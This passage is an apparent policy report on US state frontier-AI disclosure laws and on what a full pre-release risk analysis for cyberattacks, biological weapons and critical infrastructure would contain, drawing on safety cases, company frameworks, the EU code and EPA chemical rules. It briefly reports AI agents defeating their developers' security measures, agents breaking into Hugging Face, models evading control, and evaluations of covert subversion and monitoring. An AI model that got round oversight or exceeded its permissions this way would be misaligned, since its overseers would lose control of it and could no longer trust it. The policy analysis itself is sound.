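# Risk analyses for cybersecurity, biosecurity and critical infrastructure filed with US states before an AI model is released

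## What do states already require before a frontier model is released?

A frontier AI risk analysis is a developer's written account of how an AI model could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is, and what the developer has done about it. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to describe how they assess these risks and to publish some of their findings. The dangers legislators cite as reasons for the laws include cyberattacks, biological weapons and damage to critical infrastructure (power grids, water systems, hospitals). A developer's main duty at release is to publish a summary. None of the three laws requires the developer to send a state a full analysis of these dangers before releasing a model, or gives a state agency the job of reviewing one.

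The laws apply to very few companies. All three define a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model has broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can exceed the threshold by building on an older model. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large frontier developer* is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Nearly all the duties concerning risk apply to large frontier developers.

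States acted largely because Congress did not. Governor JB Pritzker gave this reason when he signed the Illinois law, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and California Governor Gavin Newsom gave the same reason in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Newsom's order also cites recent apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and recent cases of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) working to defeat their developers' security measures.

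*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains why the laws took the form of disclosure rules. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they write detailed ones early, and leaving the public exposed if they wait. California therefore has companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies some power to check. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three statutes, likewise treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

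### The three statutes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first state law of this kind. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in 2026. Developers send their filings to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and a replacement on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed the earlier text, so accounts of the RAISE Act written in 2025 are unreliable. The new law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to receive filings and write rules.

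Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The filings it requires go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and some also go to the attorney general. WTOP News misreported the law's damage threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion, and said New York requires a one-time independent audit, which is not in the amended RAISE Act.

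| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state; academic research by accredited New York universities is exempt | Same thresholds |
| Standing document on the developer's website | Frontier AI framework (large developers), reviewed yearly | Same | Same |
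| Published before or at release | Transparency report; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Sent to the state about risk | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Same, but the office must agree to any other schedule | Same as California, with updates as the agency agrees |
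| Sent to the state about the company | Nothing | Disclosure statement: identity, ownership, contacts; renewed every two years | Same, renewed yearly |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Full risk analysis sent before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Same as New York |
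| In force | 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois requirements start. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028 as the start date for transparency reports and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives that date only for the framework and the audits. The statute supports the second reading, because the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only those two duties carry the later date. A developer could still argue that it owes Illinois no risk summaries in 2027, because the summaries in a transparency report describe assessments made under the developer's framework, which Illinois does not require until 2028. This would make little practical difference, since California already requires the same summaries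 and New York will from January.

### What a developer publishes

The first of two relevant public documents is the *frontier AI framework*, a large developer's standing protocols for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The California Legislature lists ten subjects for it to cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the risks of using the model inside the company.

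California's law lists many subjects, but a developer need only describe how it "approaches" each one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that frameworks must show alignment with national and international standards and include independent assessments, which is more than the text requires. A California State Assembly committee analysis is more accurate. It says that the bill prescribes no particular standards and has developers explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. New York's wording is slightly firmer, since a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject.

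Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, before or when it deploys the model. What counts as substantial depends first on criteria in the developer's own framework. The basic report gives the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the model's languages and kinds of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use.

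Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps taken to follow the framework. The statute requires these summaries only from large developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the impression that all frontier developers must provide them. A developer may put everything into a system card, the technical document that AI companies customarily publish with a new model. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

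A company satisfies all three laws if its report appears at the same time as the model, which leaves little opportunity for anyone outside the company to act. Giving outside testers access does not trigger the requirement earlier, because making a model available mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment.

The statutes bind developers more than this suggests, because a large developer must comply with the framework it has published. For example, if a framework promises to measure *uplift* in biology before each release, meaning how much the model improves a person's performance on a harmful or related task, a company that skips the measurement has broken the law. All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But the developer decides what to promise, and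 it may weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The quality of the information the public gets therefore depends heavily on what each company has committed to.

The penalties are small relative to revenue. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. The main penalty sections in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a transparency report violates its duty but doesn't face those fines.

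### What a state receives in confidence

Each of the three states requires large developers to send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company may use a powerful model internally, for instance to write its own software, for months before selling it or without ever selling it. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California, the developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while the New York State Senate bill makes any alternative subject to the office's agreement. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the agencies must restrict access to them.

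Companies file these summaries with California on a calendar schedule, whether or not they are releasing a model. A summary might arrive before a model's release and might reveal that the model has dangerous capabilities, but it is not a pre-release analysis. It covers what could go wrong inside the company, including a model getting around the company's oversight. The public transparency report covers what a hacker or would-be poisoner could do with a subscription, but no agency receives the assessment behind that report.

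From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will also require a large frontier developer to have a current *disclosure statement* on file with the state before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model there. The statement names the company, its offices, its major owners and three contacts. It doesn't have to include anything about what the model can do. Unlike a typical licensing law, neither the New York nor the Illinois General Assembly text gives the agency grounds for refusing a filing. In both states, large developers also pay proportional shares of the cost of administering the law.

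Developers file the remaining document, the incident report, after something has gone wrong, such as an injury resulting from the theft of model weights or from loss of control of a model. If death or serious injury is imminent, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and direct the developer to report to the appropriate public authority.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

How much any of these documents must cover depends on one definition, which the three statutes share almost word for word. A *catastrophic risk* has five elements:

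1. The risk is foreseeable and material. No statute attaches a probability to either word.
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the sole cause.
3. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Property may be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count.
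4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model does one of three things: it gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it engages, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

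The California Legislature makes three exceptions, which the other two states copy. They cover lawful activity of the federal government, harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially, and information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

That last exception matters most for an analysis because it sets a rough *baseline*, which is the risk that would exist without the model, given the other tools and information available. The risk the model adds to that baseline is the *marginal risk*. The statutory baseline is unusual because a developer can cite a textbook or a public website but cannot use this exception to argue that a rival's chatbot already gives the same answer.

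Biological weapons fit the definition best. The statutes name them, and they cover a model that only gives advice while a person does everything else. A developer still has to decide what "expert-level assistance" means, since no statute defines it, and whether the model's advice goes beyond what is already public. Tailored help with a failed laboratory step would be harder to find elsewhere in similar form than a published protocol.

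**Cyberattacks** are also named, but they count only if the model itself is engaging in the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a break-in at a payments network, causing $2 billion in property damage. On a plain reading, the attack falls outside the definition because a human supervised it throughout, even though the loss is twice the threshold. If the gang instead gives an AI agent one instruction and leaves it unsupervised, the attack probably falls inside. Many realistic attacks would fall between these two cases, and the statutes define neither "cyberattack" nor "meaningful".

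California's law can arguably be read more broadly. The findings at the start of SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking among the risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and the act is to be liberally construed. This is some evidence that legislators had human attackers in mind, but it is weaker than the operative words, and New York and Illinois have neither the list nor the rule of liberal construction. A state that wants developers to analyse hacking by people with AI assistance should not assume that the present definition requires it.

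The phrase **critical infrastructure** does not appear in SB 53, the amended RAISE Act or the AI provisions of SB 315. Its absence from SB 315, the Illinois bill, is a little surprising because the sponsor's press release, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, gave the spread of AI into critical infrastructure as a reason for the bill. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, also told WTOP News that attackers had already used AI systems against a municipal water and drainage utility.

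Harm to a grid or a waterworks can still qualify, but only by meeting the general elements of the definition. An unsupervised AI cyberattack that blacks out a city and kills 60 hospital patients meets them. If a utility lawfully installs a model to balance its grid and the model's error causes the same harm, that probably does not qualify, because the model did not attack anyone, do anything resembling murder or theft, or escape anyone's control. It is also unclear whether sales and wages lost in a long blackout are a "loss of property". The statutes do not settle whether *systemic harm*, which spreads through connected systems or strikes many organisations at once through a shared cause, counts as one incident or many. If one flaw disables 300 small water utilities over a month, a developer might call that a single incident or 300 separate ones.

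### What no state requires

Compared with a requirement to file a three-domain analysis before release, the current laws have three large gaps. Large developers publish summaries of their assessments of what outsiders could do with a model, but no state receives the full assessments. No agency has to review even the summary before the model is released. No agency approves releases either, so a developer may deploy a model without waiting for an answer once it has published its report and, in New York and Illinois, filed its disclosure statement.

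The statutes also leave the method open. They do not require a *threat model*, an account of how an actor with given skills and resources could cause a harm, including the steps where the model helps. They set no standard for *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. A developer must describe its approach to *safeguards* (refusal training, filters, monitoring, restricted access), but it need not estimate the *residual risk* that remains once they are in place. It also need not present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A careful company may do all of this under its own framework, but a company can comply with much less.

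The first weakness critics noticed was in checking compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that SB 53 offers no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That was a fair description of the statute. Legislators have since addressed the problem with annual third-party audits in Illinois from 2028 and a September 2026 California law on certifying *independent verifiers*, outside bodies that test models or audit developers' claims and that developers do not control. Neither measure requires an analysis before release.

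New York comes closest to having a legal route for requiring these filings. The New York State Senate bill lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency, and gives sending frameworks to the office as an example. A rule requiring large developers to file their cyber, biological and infrastructure assessments would arguably fit within that power. It is much more doubtful that the office could also make developers wait for a review, since the power concerns reporting and publication.

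No pending state bill appears to require a filing that covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and critical infrastructure, though this is hard to confirm across fifty legislatures. California is the most likely state to introduce one. In November 2026 Governor Newsom released expert recommendations that include mandatory independent testing of models, and legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Federal pre-emption could still override any law they pass.

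## What would a complete risk analysis contain?

The state laws leave the contents of a risk analysis almost entirely to the developer. A legislature that wanted something fuller could draw on AI companies' own safety frameworks, an EU code for AI developers and the hazard filings of chemical plants, which all cover similar topics. Together they suggest eight parts that an analysis needs, whatever the danger.

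### The eight parts

An analysis should open by identifying the exact version of the model to be released, the tools attached to it, who will have access, and how. The means of access matters because a company can monitor and cut off customers who use a model through its website, but it can't take back weights it has posted for download. The reviewer should be able to confirm that customers will get the version the developer tested, or else see a list of the differences. In a weak analysis, the developer describes a family of models in general terms and reports tests of an earlier model.

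Threat models come next, because they determine what is worth testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by the research nonprofit METR, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common threat models. Infrastructure appears there as a target of cyberattacks, not as a separate threat. Meta's biological scenarios are fairly specific. In one, a small cell of people with low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently. A reviewer can ask which step of that scenario the model makes easier. "Misuse by malicious actors" gives a reviewer nothing to check, because it doesn't specify who the actors are, what steps they take or what harm results. It also helps to see which scenarios the developer considered and dropped.

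Companies differ most in the **baseline** against which they measure added risk. In the frameworks METR compared, OpenAI measures biological assistance against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, which could let a developer discount help that rival models already give. If each release is compared only with the one before, small increases can compound unnoticed. Ten successive releases that each raise the chance of an attack by 5 per cent raise it by 63 per cent in total, though no developer reports a large increase. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it attributes to the newest model help that older ones already give. The statutory baseline, which leaves out other foundation models, is closer to a fixed one. Whichever baseline is used, the developer should state its date, list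 the tools it includes, and show that the people in the comparison group actually had them. Saying only that the information is available online is weak, because it does not show that anyone could use it.

Capability evidence shows what the model can do with its safeguards switched off, because a refusal can otherwise look like an inability. Elicitation, or how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, matters just as much, but only seven of METR's twelve frameworks address it. A single benchmark score with no account of that effort is almost no evidence that a model can't do something. A reviewer also needs the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and computing budget the testers gave the model, and some complete transcripts, including failures.

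The developer should present its evidence about safeguards separately, as OpenAI does internally. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes one report on whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold and another on how the safeguards are designed and whether they work. A reviewer should be able to learn from the safeguards report who attacked the safeguards, for how long, which attacks succeeded, and how quickly the developer noticed. The report should also include failure rates, because a list of safeguards can sound impressive without showing how well they work.

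For each threat model, the developer should state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and the main uncertainties. A reviewer should be able to follow the reasoning from the earlier parts of the analysis to the rating. Common failures are rating a risk "low" without defining the term and leaving some of the threat models unrated.

An analysis also needs a decision rule and the names or positions of the people who applied it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a partial example. Under it, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework makes clear who decides, but the word "sufficiently" leaves them nearly all the discretion. OpenAI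 has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A reviewer should check that the rule predates the test results, because a company that has already seen the results can always write a rule that the model passes.

Finally, the developer should name observable events that would change its conclusion, such as a theft of the weights, a published technique that defeats the filters, or an outside team getting a much higher score on the same test. A general promise to keep monitoring the situation is not enough, because it doesn't commit the company to anything.

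### The safety case

A developer could fill in all eight parts without explaining why, together, they show that the release is safe. A safety case is meant to supply that reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and stresses that the argument must be defensible.

A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim is the statement the developer wants a reader to accept. The evidence is the test results, records and expert reviews. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller premises that someone can test. A system card can contain hundreds of test results and a conclusion without any argument connecting them.

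Suppose a developer plans to sell access to a new model through its own service and keep the weights private. It claims that *this release does not materially raise the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack*. A short version of the case might look like this:

| Premise | Evidence | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The threat models cover every realistic route from this model to a catastrophic attack | Records of past attacks; a search by outside experts for missing routes | The claim fails for the missing route |
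| 2. On every route, the model fails at an essential step that attackers cannot manage with existing tools | Tests with safeguards off; a comparison group without the model | The developer must rely on its safeguards for that route |
| 3. The testers got at least as much out of the model as a capable attacker could | Logs of tools, budgets and retraining; a second team's attempts | The evidence for premise 2 collapses on every route |
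| 4. The developer's monitoring would stop most attempts anyway | Trials in which hired attackers try to get past it | Little changes, because the tests behind premise 2 did not count on monitoring |

The argument is that an attacker who can't complete an essential step, even with the model's help, can't complete the attack. Monitoring is a second safeguard.

Premise 3 is the most worrying. A model might fail to break into a test network fifty times because the testers gave it only twenty minutes per attempt and no means of taking notes. If a criminal group then gives it three days and better software, the model might succeed. The test results would be accurate, but they would show only what the model could do under the testers' constraints. The developer would then have to rely on monitoring that stops "most" attempts, which isn't enough when one success could be catastrophic. So the case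 fails if this premise is false, even if every reported test result is correct. A missing route would also defeat the claim, but a security expert has some chance of spotting one by reading the filing. Nobody can spot weak elicitation that way unless the developer records what its testers did.

A real assessment has a similar structure. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because the absence of known attempts would mean little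 if OpenAI could not detect the reasoning.

### A developer's own list

In September 2026, two months after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI set out what it thinks safety cases should cover. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

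OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of misalignment incidents (cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions). The technical safeguards include training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it, with an automatic pause if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. The operational part is more useful as a model for a state filing. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague from outside the authoring team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security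 vulnerability, the company follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

These guidelines cover training and, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, leave out both internal and external deployment. They therefore don't address what a hacker or would-be poisoner could do with a released model. A state could borrow the written dissent, the individual vetoes and the pause plan, but it would need another source for the threat models and the baseline.

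The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is doubtful for a different reason. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he calls the guidelines a good aspirational list and says that fully carrying them out would be a great improvement. But he doesn't think the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about the habit of enumerating risks. That worry applies to any analysis built from threat models, since a developer can show that it has dealt with each danger on its list without showing that the list is complete.

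OpenAI has since gone further, by its own account. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as a process already in use and says a model needs a safety review to advance to each stage, from research to internal use to public release.

### Two working templates

Two existing filing systems show what a government can ask for. The newer one is in the EU, where the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The report describes how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, which under the code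 include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks (among them attacks on critical infrastructure), loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The code is strongest on the last parts of an analysis. The company must justify accepting the remaining risks, describe how it decided to go ahead, and name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, according to METR's comparison. Otherwise, a company whose model had passed every tier would have no further tier at which to stop. The weakness is that the company writes the tiers itself. It can also decline to sign the code and show compliance with the Act some other way, though since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to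 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A state filing modelled on the European one might require little extra work from the largest companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already addresses catastrophic risks, as California law defines them, together with systemic risks, as EU law defines them.

The older template concerns factories. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, adopted it with *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996). A plant that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical must file a risk management plan. Under EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2019), the analysis behind the plan has three main elements:

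1. A worst-case scenario, in which a vessel or pipe fails and releases the quantity that would carry dangerous effects the greatest distance.
2. For all but the lowest-hazard processes, an alternative scenario that is more likely than the worst case. It must reach people or places outside the plant unless no such scenario exists, as EPA guidance explains.
3. A history of the plant's accidents over the past five years, which the plant must also consider when it chooses the alternative scenario.

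California runs a similar accidental release prevention programme. It covers more chemicals and sets lower thresholds for some of them, and local agencies receive the plans.

Some of the detail transfers well to AI. In the alternative scenario, a plant may count a safeguard only if it could withstand the event that caused the release and would still work, according to the rule as printed in J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program*. By the same logic, a developer could not count its account bans or usage monitoring in a scenario where someone steals the weights, because the thief would run the model on other computers. Refusal training would count for little, since the thief could retrain the model. The plant may model a release with proprietary software only if it gives the agency access to that software. EPA lightens the duties for a process if its worst case would not reach the public,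 it has caused no deaths or injuries outside the plant in five years, and the plant has coordinated its emergency response with local services. After reasonable inquiry, the plant's representative has to sign a statement that the information is true, accurate and complete.

An AI developer's risk analysis might describe theft of the model's weights as the worst case, and a moderately skilled criminal getting past its filters as a more likely case. The accident history would include escapes and near misses during testing, because few models stay on the market for five years.

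A worst-case scenario for an AI model would describe what could happen much less precisely than one for a plant that stores chlorine. Engineers can use methods their industry accepts to calculate how far a known quantity of chlorine will drift on a given wind. There is no accepted method for calculating how far the harm from a model's help with hacking will spread, and the victims may live far from the company.

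EPA's chemical rule avoids a weakness in the European code. It tells every plant which kinds of scenario to analyse, so a company can't file only the ones that make it look safe. The European code is better at making a company explain its decision to go ahead. A state could combine the two by specifying the kinds of scenario a developer must analyse and requiring it to give its reasons for releasing the model.

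### Who has to prove what?

A developer may conclude even a well-organised analysis with "we found no evidence of danger" or with "we have evidence of safety", which sound alike. The first reports the result of a search, and it supports the second only to the extent that the search would have found any danger that was there.

How much a clean test result should reassure a reviewer depends on how often the tests would catch a dangerous capability. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has such a capability, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch it 95 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If they would catch it only 30 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 15 per cent. The developer can truthfully write "we found no evidence of danger" in both cases.

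Under current state law, a company takes less legal risk by writing "We found no evidence" than by making a stronger claim, because the sentence is true even if the company hardly looked. An attorney general could still call it misleading under the ban on misleading statements, but would then have to show how poor the search was.

Even a leading developer's tests can miss behaviour that appears soon after people start using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that the company released for limited internal use. Staff then saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests. These failures were unwanted actions by the model, not misuse by criminals, so the case is only indirect evidence about cyberattacks or pathogens.

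One serious objection to making developers prove safety is that a strict demand for proof would block every release, including those that help defenders repair their software. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and no one can prove that none of them will ever lead to a disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor commissioned, says that policy should balance benefits against material risks, and acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are. It also says that the science of AI evaluation lacks rigour. This makes safety hard to prove, but it also makes a clean test result less reassuring. The report rejects waiting for harm to occur. It calls for policymakers to use modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harms, and for independent checks on companies' safety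 claims.

A safety case requires the developer to show only that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use, not that it is safe in every use, which would be impossible. If the evidence is limited, the developer can narrow the stated use, for example by releasing the model to vetted security firms first.

When tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, a sensible rule is to assume the model has it and require the developer to base its safety argument on its safeguards. OpenAI already does something like this. In December 2025 it was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg Government brief. In August 2026 it applied its strictest security to work on Astra, its most capable model line, after determining that the models "may" have a critical level of cyber capability. Some of the work stayed on hold until the company could move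 it to more secure systems. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

By December 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, were proposing that all companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they didn't specify who would enforce this or what role governments would play. Without enforcement, a company could stop demonstrating its safeguards as soon as a competitor got ahead.

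The case for putting this burden on developers by law is fairly strong. The developer has the model, the test logs and the staff to run more tests, and it chooses the release date. A state agency has none of these. A mistaken release of weights is also permanent, whereas a mistaken delay loses revenue and some months of useful work, including work on defence. But the law could require a much shorter filing from a developer whose tests do rule out the dangerous steps and whose records show how hard the testers tried, much as EPA asks less of a plant whose worst accident would stay inside the fence.

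## What would the cybersecurity analysis have to show?

The cybersecurity analysis has to show who could use the AI model to do something they can't do now, against what kind of target, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop them. Testers can let a model attack a practice network without hurting anyone, so the analysis can draw on more direct measurement than one about biological weapons. It is harder to work out from those measurements what real attackers could do.

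### Four threat models

A cyberattack usually takes several steps. The attacker finds a flaw in a system, builds an *exploit* (a working way to use the flaw), gets inside, and moves through the network to the data or systems they want to steal or damage. Many attackers repeat this against hundreds of targets. Different steps hold back different attackers, and a model may help a lot with one step and very little with another. An analysis should therefore separate at least four threat models.

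| Threat model | What limits the harm now | Where a model helps most | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice criminal | Lack of skill at nearly every step | Using known flaws and moving through a network | Trials comparing novices with and without the model |
| Skilled criminal group | Shortage of skilled people's time | Operating at scale | Cost, speed and success rate of complete simulated attacks |
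| State | Strong defences around the best targets | Finding unknown flaws and building exploits for them | Discovery of flaws in real, well-protected software |
| AI agent acting outside its instructions | The model's own restraint, and the developer's containment | Any step, if the agent treats an attack as a way to finish its task | Tests of whether the model stays within limits and whether monitoring stops it |

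There is little evidence on how much AI helps novices carry out cyberattacks. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI models through the stages of a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the bureau judged the program to let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and said some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI had no comparison group of novices working without AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did not measure help to human attackers in its latest tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A developer that wants to show its model does not help novices will probably have to run its own comparison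 of novices working with and without it.

AI helps skilled criminals mainly by letting them attack more targets. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records and mostly used ARTEX. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), argues that skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because there were so few skilled attackers. AI agents make it practical to search anyone's forgotten websites and old software. An analysis therefore shouldn't assume that a small organisation is safe because nobody would bother to attack it.

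State-backed groups use the same tools, but counts of their victims vary. iAfrica reports that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. In another case, attackers went through a backup provider to target its customers. The widely reported figure of 2,250 is the number of customers they targeted, and investigators had confirmed at least 162 break-ins. A developer that forecasts harm from past attacks needs to state whether it is counting targets or confirmed break-ins.

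These cases also show how hard it is to set the baseline. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, says that tools like ARTEX let attackers work faster and on a larger scale but don't change their techniques or the flaws they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The FBI found that attackers mostly run ARTEX on cheap Chinese models with few restrictions. An American developer could reasonably argue that its model adds little risk for ordinary break-ins, because a criminal it refuses can switch to one of those. The argument is much weaker for unknown flaws in well-protected software, where the newest restricted models appear to be ahead. Help with those flaws also falls outside the state laws' exception for public information.

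### Tests, from weakest to strongest

Question sets are the weakest evidence. They ask a model about security concepts or have it choose the right answer to a technical problem. A high score shows that the model knows the subject, but not that it can carry out an attack.

Isolated challenges require the model to carry out a task, such as a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Models' success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at such tasks, according to the AI Security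 Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

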